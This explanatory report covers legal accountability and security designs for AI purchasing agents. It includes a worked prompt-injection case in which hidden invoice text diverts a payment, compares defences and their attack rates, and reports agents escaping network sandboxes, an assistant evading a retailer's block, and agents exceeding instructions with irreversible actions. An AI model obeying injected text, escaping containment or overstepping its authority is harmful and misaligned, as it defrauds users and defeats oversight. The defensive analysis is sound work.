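*When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) concludes that the legal principles for assigning responsibility are still sound, and that businesses mainly lack a fast way to prove who authorized an agent. Blycha and colleagues, however, think courts are too slow for machine-speed commerce. They describe a "legal attribution gap" covering both liability for harm and ownership of what agents produce. Kech's view seems right for a duplicate steel order, which ordinary contract law covers. The law is less clear when agents from several firms jointly do something unlawful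 that none of the firms asked for, such as fixing prices.

### Registration and disclosure

Blycha and colleagues propose a legal registry that would attach every AI system to an identified person or firm. They want registration to be a condition of taking part in the economy, and they argue that organizations should admit only registered agents. Cancelling an agent's authority through the registry would act as a "legal kill switch".

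Existing registration law is much narrower. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers register high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, in a database. Buying steel is not on the high-risk list. Even if it were, one entry would cover the vendor's product, and a supplier could not use it to find out which of the four hundred customers had placed an order. Chan and colleagues suggested a more limited duty in 2024, under which governments could make banks ask for an ID before an AI system makes a large payment.

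Companies voluntarily disclose little about their agents. *The AI Agent Index*, published by Casper, Bailey and colleagues in 2025, examined 67 agent systems. About 70% had public documentation, but only 19% had a published safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an outside safety evaluation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Staufer, Feng and colleagues in 2026, looked more closely at 30 prominent products and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Most of the 30 products also had no documented practice of telling people that they were dealing with an AI.

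The agents in the two editions were selected differently, so the editions don't show a trend, and developers may have disclosed more since. Both editions cover products and their makers, but neither measures how often a supplier that receives a bad order can find the firm running that copy of the agent, which is the evidence most needed to support this view.

### When a name isn't enough

The most common objection is that criminals won't register. Services could respond by requiring IDs for risky actions and limiting agents without them, so that a scammer without an ID would at least stand out. That would also shut out honest people who run their own agents, unless they had an easy way to get an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a possible model in Let's Encrypt, a free service that automated certificates for websites.

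Criminals can also steal an ID or register a shell company. A stolen ID could get an innocent firm blamed, which is why the same paper says investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A shell company could pass an LEI check and still have no money when the supplier sues. Insurance or a deposit behind the agent would protect the supplier better than knowing the company's name.

Even a rich and well-known owner may dispute that it did anything wrong. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. California could sue because it knew whose agents they were, but the court will have to decide whether the safeguards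 were adequate.

A harder objection is that owners may not have been able to foresee what their agent would do. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what that side's programmer had known when writing the program. That approach works poorly for the purchasing agent, because no programmer wrote a rule that made it reorder steel after a false report.

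Blycha and colleagues reply that negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a firm that deploys one should expect that kind of trouble, and the agent's unpredictability is part of the risk the firm accepted. This is a sensible reading of the older cases, but those cases concerned accidents caused by people and things, and courts have not yet widely applied it to agents.

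Strict liability makes a firm pay whether or not it was careless, so it would avoid the question of foresight. The paper treats strict liability as unsettled and warns that firms may stop using agents if they can't measure or insure the risk. It also argues that no responsible director could deploy such an agent without limiting its authority and keeping the power to revoke it. At the bicycle-rack maker, a rule requiring the manager to approve repeat orders would have prevented the second invoice, whoever was liable for it.

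## The case for limiting what an agent can do, whoever it is

A rule that requires the manager to approve repeat orders restricts what the agent does, and it doesn't depend on the agent's identity. Many security researchers would rely mainly on rules of this kind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and let ordinary software around the model decide which actions go ahead. The argument applies whatever causes the model to misbehave, because the same check can stop a wrong payment whether it results from a hidden instruction or a mistake.

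### A wrong payment with valid signatures

On day 40, the purchasing agent receives the steel supplier's invoice for $5,800. Suppose a thief has broken into the supplier's billing system and added a line in white type, which tells the agent to pay a different account. The agent obeys, and everyone runs the checks described so far:

1. The supplier's agent signed the message containing the invoice, and the signature is valid.
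2. The purchasing agent's credential is current, and its software matches the approved version.
3. Its access token allows it to pay invoices on the manufacturer's behalf.
4. Its signature covers the whole payment instruction, including the account number, so the bank knows that nobody changed it on the way.
5. A chain of credentials leads from the agent to the purchasing manager and the registered company.

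Every check passes, and the thief gets $5,800. Christodorescu and colleagues write, "Authentication establishes origin rather than safety or correctness." Hiding the agent's credentials from the model, as AIMS requires, wouldn't prevent the theft either.

### The confused deputy

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to it, and the compiler overwrote the records.

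Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions that each identify a particular thing and allow the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give the compiler another for the debugging file. A customer with no capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one. UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* give the familiar example of the handle an operating system issues to a program for one open file.

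The purchasing agent is in the compiler's position. Its authority to pay comes from the manufacturer, but the account number comes from the invoice. An access token with the scope `pay-invoices` has the same weakness as the compiler's permission, because it lets the agent pay but leaves the choice of payee open. A capability for this payment could be much narrower:

```
action:   pay the steel supplier's account on file
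limit:    $5,800
uses:     1
expires:  day 45
```

The agent could use this permission or leave it unused, but it couldn't redirect the money.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applies Hardy's idea to language models. Engineers can fix a compiler so that it keeps its two authorities apart, but a language model processes the manager's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Adaptive testing supports that doubt, since persistent attackers have got past both filters and training-based defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary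 application code held.

David C suggests a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read the supplier's invoice could do only what the manufacturer would let the supplier do, which doesn't include paying bills from the manufacturer's account. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the rule's originator had acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Researchers have since looked for protection that restricts agents less.

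### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply the principle to each tool call:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules stating which tools the agent may call and with what inputs.
2. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that they don't allow.
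3. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules.
4. A solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules permit anything the old ones didn't, examines each change. A change that only narrows the rules takes effect at once, while one that widens them needs approval.

For the invoice, the rules might be:

```
allow read_invoice(supplier = "steel-supplier")
allow pay(account = "<account on file>", amount <= 5800)
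```

The white text might lead the model that writes the rules to add the thief's account. The solver would detect that this widens what the rules allow, and the manager would get a question about a new payee.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, such as making payments and travel bookings, along with attacks that try to divert the agent (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the number of tasks completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results assume a careless user who approves every widening of the rules. When a person reviewed the rules properly on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

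Consent fatigue may make real users behave more like the careless user. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent.

### Isolation

A sandbox confines an agent to certain files and network addresses. A strict sandbox might stop the purchasing agent from visiting suppliers' websites because the agent can also read confidential prices. If a laxer sandbox let the agent do both, a malicious page could trick it into sending the prices out. Kim and colleagues argue that no fixed list of addresses solves this, because visiting a site is usually harmless unless the request contains something confidential.

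The Flowsh system tracks how information moves while an agent runs commands on a computer. It records which files and sites each command reads and labels the output by how far to trust it and who may see it. When a command combines sources, the output carries the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the price list, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read a contract, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Flowsh holds back file changes until it has checked them and blocks network requests that would break the policy. It asks the user only about actions it can't confirm are safe.

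The researchers compared Flowsh with a lax sandbox that also asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test with no human approvals, none of the 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output after the injection.

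A sandbox also has to withstand the agent inside it. In the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this service was not properly checked, and that the incident shows poor containment, not that containment is impossible. That is a fair reading of this one incident, but containment still requires the sandbox's builders to find every such route before the agents do.

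### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted material. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the entire plan as a short program. It never reads the invoice.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the information the plan needs.
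3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those tags against a security policy and allows or refuses the call.

The plan for the steel invoice might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice("steel-supplier")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice)
pay(account = on_file("steel-supplier"), amount = amount)
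```

The white text can't change the payee or add a second payment, because the privileged model finished the program before anyone opened the invoice. But the text could still make the quarantined model return $58,000 as the total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out this weakness in fixed plans generally. CaMeL addresses it with the tags and the policy. One policy in *CaMeLoT* covers payments:

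```
AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))
```

`AG` means "at every step of every possible path through the plan", and a tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. The agent is therefore not allowed to send money if untrusted text supplied the recipient or the amount. Nikolaou and colleagues check such policies before the plan runs. If a plan fails the check, their system shows the privileged model how the plan could go wrong and prompts it to fix the plan.

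Under this policy, the agent can't take the $5,800 from the invoice. It could multiply four tonnes by the agreed price of $1,450 a tonne, but that price came from the supplier's quote, which is also untrusted. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the user can endorse such data, which means marking it as trusted. In the paper's example, a user who endorses an email listing ten jobs makes one decision instead of approving each job separately. If the manager endorsed the quote on day 3, the agent could use its price for both the order and the payment.

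*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, using a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. With CaMeL protecting each agent separately, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all crossed from one agent to another. If the purchasing agent copied text from an invoice into its instructions to the delivery checker, the checker would treat that text as a genuine request. The paper's fix, which sends instructions and data through separate channels, stopped every attack in the test.

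On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had fixed its plan before any data was read. Stronger models seem better at anticipating what a plan will need, so the loss may keep shrinking.

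The attack results are less informative about current models, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without any added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, since participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

CaMeL lowers an agent's success rate more when the agent has to click through ordinary screens, as the purchasing agent would on a supplier's website with no tools for agents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of work by having the planner prepare branches for what might appear on the screen. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. Misleading content could still push the agent into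 the wrong branch of its plan.

A looser design, *Twin Agent* (2026), lets one agent explore untrusted material and send short hints to a second agent that acts. It preserves much of the original agent's usefulness but offers no formal guarantee.

### No more than two of three

Some developers prefer a rule they can apply without building an interpreter. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can use that combination to steal data, and people who connect several MCP tools may create it without noticing.

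Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check. Meta's version covers the diverted payment, in which the thief steals money without needing private data.

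The purchasing agent has all three properties, so the manufacturer might split the work between two agents. One could read invoices but have no access to the bank or to confidential prices. The other could make payments but read only the manufacturer's own records. The first would have to pass its findings to the second in a restricted form, such as an order number that the payment system checks. If it passed on free text, the paying agent would again be processing untrustworthy input.

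Meta gives worked examples but no test results, and the examples don't show how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks agents still complete. Meta also admits that the rule fits poorly with background work in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that buys steel for 90 days while its manager does something else is doing that kind of work.

### The cost in completed tasks

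Critics can argue that limiting what an agent can do makes it much less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with other defences, including PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL stopped more attacks, but PromptArmor let the agent complete more than twice as many tasks.

| Source | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
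| Shi and colleagues | Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Kim and colleagues | Flowsh | 0% with the defence | 7.9 points below a lax sandbox |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | CaMeL | 45% → 5% | 70% → 32.5% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | PromptArmor | 45% → 12.5% | 70% → 75% |

The sources used different models and tasks, so only figures from the same source are comparable. Filters can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes when there is no attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's task completion rate without attacks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

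Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair to strict defences. Earlier studies found that such defences reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they counted only tasks that the protected agent finished without human help. In practice, an unprotected agent would keep stopping for approval before consequential actions. The researchers propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions. An earlier secure design needed up to 1.9 times as many interventions as their own agent.

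How much usefulness to give up for security depends on the action. Willison notes that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. A manufacturer would probably feel the same about payments, but it might accept a weaker defence for an agent that only compares published bolt prices.

### Limits that depend on identity

Supporters of identity systems reply that somebody has to know whose limits to apply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) accepts that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent may take, but it also tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. A bank can't enforce a $5,800 limit on a purchasing agent if it can return under another name and get a new limit.

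Even agents with known identities can exceed a limit together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task that allows one purchase in total. If two agents each have permission to buy one item, they can buy two between them. A shared reservation prevents this, but the system has to link both agents to the same task.

The reply is strongest when outsiders enforce the limits. But the manufacturer can restrict its own agent's payments to accounts on file without asking suppliers to adopt a new identity standard, and that restriction alone would have stopped the thief.

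### Rules for a three-month task

All these designs need someone to state what the agent may do. Christodorescu and colleagues, who favour such limits, concede that nobody has a reliable way to translate ordinary instructions into formal rules. A language model can write the rules, as in Progent, but they are not guaranteed to match what the user meant. "Keep us in steel for 90 days" is especially hard to translate, because buying another four tonnes could be sensible restocking or a costly mistake, depending on what has already arrived.

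Leaving the details to the agent makes attacks easier. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that asks the user to be more specific if a task is too vague to protect. Asking works for installing a software package, but on day 1 the purchasing manager can't name a bolt supplier that the agent won't discover until day 50.

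*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests authorizing an agent to explore first. The purchasing agent could search for bolt suppliers and compare prices, then ask for permission to order from one of them. The manager would still have to approve the new supplier, but could reuse that approval for later orders within a set limit.

The tests don't show how well this would work over three months. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged only 4.9 tool calls, about as many as the purchasing agent might need to pay one invoice.

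## Must an agent identify itself to the websites it uses?

Suppose the new bolt supplier that the purchasing agent finds on day 50 has only an ordinary website, with no MCP server or Agent Card. The agent opens the site in a browser, reads the prices and fills in the order form as a person would. The supplier may never notice that the visitor is a program.

Many site owners want agents to identify themselves so they can admit some, charge others and refuse the rest. One reason is the cost of serving automated traffic. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites reports that programs account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and more than half of the traffic measured by Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. Another reason is advertising revenue, because agents have no use for sponsored listings. Amazon's advertising revenue was roughly $68.6 billion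 in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

The opposing view is that an agent working for a user is a kind of browser. Safari can fill in a shopper's address and card number without asking the shop, and on this view an agent that also chooses the product is doing more of the same job. People who hold this view also worry that shops would misuse an agent's identification. Amazon, for example, launched its own shopping agents in 2025, so it has a commercial reason to block competing agents.

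### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user sends the Assistant to Amazon, it takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Judge Milan Smith describes this process in the appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

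Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its agents could not use the store. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to send a string disclosing that an agent was active, because such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

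Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal claim required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

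On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's servers, because Amazon sent pages to the user's computer and screenshots went to Perplexity only after that. Amazon replied that the Assistant is very different from Safari because it acts on its own under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, and said that much depended on choosing the right analogy.

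The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August and cancelled the order. Smith reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company, and that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant as a tool. Courts also read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and Smith noted that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

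Smith ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence so far, and left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. He also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't relay their traffic through the user's computer. That probably includes the purchasing agent, because software that works for 90 days is likely to run on a vendor's servers, which would contact the bolt supplier directly.

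Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). No court had ruled on the new claims by then.

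Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Shoppers who used Muse got a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta had already said that it keeps people's passwords and payment methods in secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them.

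Under current law in the western states, an agent that runs in its user's own browser probably doesn't commit computer fraud by not identifying itself. But the user may be breaking a contract, and a shop that can detect the agent is free to block it.

### How Web Bot Auth works

User-agent strings are poor evidence because any program can send any text. An agent can call itself Chrome, and a stranger's scraper can call itself the purchasing agent. Web Bot Auth replaces the string with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work for Cloudflare and Google, describe a procedure that would work like this for the bolt supplier:

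1. The agent's vendor creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, it adds a header pointing to that domain. It signs the header together with the name of the site it is visiting, and includes a time of creation, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The supplier, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the file, finds the key with that fingerprint and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the file for later visits.
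4. If the signature is valid, the supplier applies whatever policy it has for that vendor. It might allow more requests, show a different page or refuse.

The signed request might be:

```
GET /prices/m8-bolts HTTP/1.1
Host: bolts.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent-vendor.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1799402400;expires=1799402460;
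  keyid="<fingerprint of the key>";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:<signature>:
```

Here `@authority` stands for the supplier's domain. Neither firm needs to have heard of the other. If an agent sends an unsigned request, the supplier can refuse it and ask for a signature.

A valid signature proves the request came from someone who holds a key published at the vendor's address. It also lets the supplier recognise the same vendor next time. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. If all four hundred customers' agents sign under the vendor's address, the supplier can't tell the bicycle-rack maker's agent from the other 399. The bicycle-rack maker could publish its own key, since the draft allows keys that represent a company and forbids only those tied to an individual.

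The signature in the example also covers very little of the request, so someone who copied it could use it to fetch any other page on the supplier's site until it expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and advises agents to sign the page address too. But it leaves signing the contents optional, so a supplier shouldn't treat such a signature as proof of an order.

Agents can also decline to sign. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn sites not to conclude anything from its absence. An agent with a bad record can abandon one address and set up another. Web Bot Auth therefore protects honest vendors from impostors, but it wouldn't have revealed Comet to Amazon unless Perplexity had agreed to sign. Vendors' incentive to sign depends on whether sites treat signed agents better or mainly use signatures to block them.

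### Its status and use

The IETF approved a working group in October 2025. Its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), covers programs that authenticate as belonging to a company or product. The earlier proposal for the group, also called *Web Bot Auth*, put most "agentic" uses out of scope because they were more uncertain and complex. The group's protocol may therefore suit search crawlers better than agents that log in and buy things.

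The version described here is 01, from August 2026. It is an individual draft intended for the standards track, and the group has not adopted it. The group had planned to submit finished specifications by 30 April, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal website. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), lets an agent publish its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. Kirazci works for Amazon.

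Meunier and Major had to allow for deployed software that sends an older form of the header, so some agents already sign their requests. The guide lists Cloudflare among those that check signatures. Neither source reports how many agents sign or how many sites treat them differently, so it is hard to say whether the protocol has had much effect in practice.

A site owner may also want to tell visiting programs how they may use the site's content, for example whether they may train a model on it. A separate IETF group is working on this, but its work neither authenticates the programs nor checks whether they comply (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*).

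### Three separate questions

Arguments about identification often run together whether the visitor is an agent, whose agent it is, and whether it has permission. Each needs different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor an agent? | A valid signature from an address used only by agents | A user-agent string, or the lack of a signature |
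| Whose agent is it? | A credential naming the firm, or a login to the firm's account | A signature from the vendor |
| Does it have permission? | A record of what the firm allowed, plus the site's own terms | Either of these without the other |

In the Amazon case, the second question was easy to answer because customers had logged in to their accounts. The first was harder because Amazon couldn't reliably tell which visits involved the Assistant. Sites can look for unusual behaviour, such as very fast clicks or an attempt to copy the whole site, but an agent that reads six pages at a human pace would look like a person. Customers had given the Assistant permission but Amazon had refused it, and much of the public argument was about whose decision should count.

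Flanagan points out that whether a site needs to identify an agent depends on the problem it wants to solve. A bolt supplier worried about server load only needs to limit requests, but if it ships goods on credit, it needs to know who it is dealing with.

### What linked identifiers could reveal

Flanagan accepts that a website can learn that its visitor is an agent without learning who sent it. The danger is that the information agents and services exchange to establish trust could let different services connect one person's activities.

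Trackers and data brokers already link records of people's web browsing. A browsing record shows only that someone visited several airlines' websites, while an agent's instructions could show that the person needs a seat suited to a medical condition, has a spending limit, and has to reach a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan also mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, who are looking for affordable housing, or who want a new contract without alerting their current clients. Linked records from such agents would reveal what people were trying to do, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to let an agent make. No single airline or landlord needs all this information, but someone who could match their records might reconstruct it.

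Firms have secrets of this kind too. If a bolt supplier learned the purchasing agent's budget, and that the factory would stop on Friday without bolts, the supplier could raise its price.

This concern conflicts with the case for accountability. The delegation records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose share an identifier that would let an investigator follow a whole job, but anyone else who obtained the records could do the same. Flanagan's examples are hypothetical, but the risk seems real enough to justify keeping such records with each firm and releasing them only in a dispute.

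### A different identifier for each site

One technical answer is to give every site a different identifier for the same customer, as Hardt's AAuth does. Suppliers could still match the manufacturer by its delivery address or bank account. The server that issues the identifiers also holds all of them, so the manufacturer has to trust it.

With Web Bot Auth, by contrast, an agent shows the same address to every site. This reveals little while four hundred firms share the vendor's address. But if the manufacturer publishes its own key so that suppliers can tell it apart from the vendor's other customers, they can also recognise it everywhere.

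### Proof of a single fact

An agent could instead prove one relevant fact, such as that its owner is a registered company, and keep the rest private. Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to do this:

1. The manufacturer registers with an anchor, an organization that checks applicants against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
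2. On its first visit to the bolt supplier, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything further. The supplier learns that the anchor has endorsed this visitor but not who the visitor is.
3. The proof includes a number derived from the supplier's domain and the current period. If the agent applies twice in that period, the number repeats and the supplier can refuse. At any other site the number would be different.
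4. The supplier issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests. The agent uses it on later visits, which the supplier can't link to one another.

Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, collected the purposes for which sites want authentication. The two designs serve them differently:

| What the site wants to do | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
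|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests | Yes | Yes |
| Admit only agents that meet some criterion | By keeping a list of addresses | By choosing which anchors to accept |
| Block one particular agent | Yes, until it changes address | No |
| Audit one agent's behaviour | Yes | No |

The last two rows are drawbacks of anonymity. If one customer of an anchor starts guessing passwords on the supplier's site, the supplier can't single it out and may have to stop accepting that anchor. Where registration costs little, an abuser can also obtain several credentials. If an anchor has only a few customers, knowing the anchor nearly identifies the visitor. A site might still recognise an agent by its network address or by unusual features of its browser.

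The early draft dates from July, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has had little security analysis. They also note that the underlying protocol doesn't yet appear to produce the site-specific number in step 3. Even a finished version would protect the purchasing agent only while it browsed, because an order for bolts needs a name and a delivery address.

### Personhood credentials

A site might care only that a real person is behind each account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose in 2024. An issuer checks that someone is a real person, perhaps from a passport or an iris scan, and gives each person only one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they hold a credential without giving their name, and they use a different pseudonym at each site. The issuer and the websites shouldn't be able to link those pseudonyms, even if they cooperate.

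The limit of one credential per person would make fake reviews much more expensive. A seller who wanted a hundred false reviewers would need a hundred people's credentials, although some people would probably sell theirs. If there are several issuers, one person may be able to get a credential from each. If there is only one, people who are rejected or lack the right documents could lose access to many sites at once.

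A personhood credential also doesn't show that a human is clicking. The purchasing manager could let the agent use hers, and Adler and colleagues see a legitimate use in letting an agent prove that it acts for a real person. But that proof is of limited value to the bolt supplier, because the company, not the manager, owes it money. If the manager left in week five, she would take her credential with her, and the agent would need another before it could order more bolts.

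## Do the communication protocols withstand attack?

A steel supplier that publishes an MCP server or an Agent Card no longer has to guess from browsing behaviour whether a visitor is a program. The supplier and the firm running the visiting agent then rely on the rules of MCP and A2A to keep their dealings safe. Researchers have analysed these protocols and tested them in laboratory systems and on live servers. The weaknesses they found have three main causes: gaps in the specifications, careless deployment, and language models' tendency to follow instructions in their input.

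### What A2A's rules leave out

In September, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, looked for weaknesses in A2A 1.0 that would remain even if every developer followed the specification perfectly. They assumed that all parties obey every requirement and recommendation and switch on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. A weakness counted only if it broke one of the specification's own security goals. Their method had four steps:

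1. Language models went through the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules of behaviour. After merging the results and checking them against the original text, the researchers had 929 formal statements.
2. They used the 283 statements about states and changes of state to build a state machine, which is a map of every situation an exchange can be in and every permitted move between them. The finished map had 37 states and 76 moves.
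3. A model searched the map for missing protections, such as a sensitive step that requires no permission. Five runs produced 17 candidates.
4. A model then tried to disprove each candidate, for example by finding a rule that would prevent the attack. Three of the researchers reviewed the 16 that survived.

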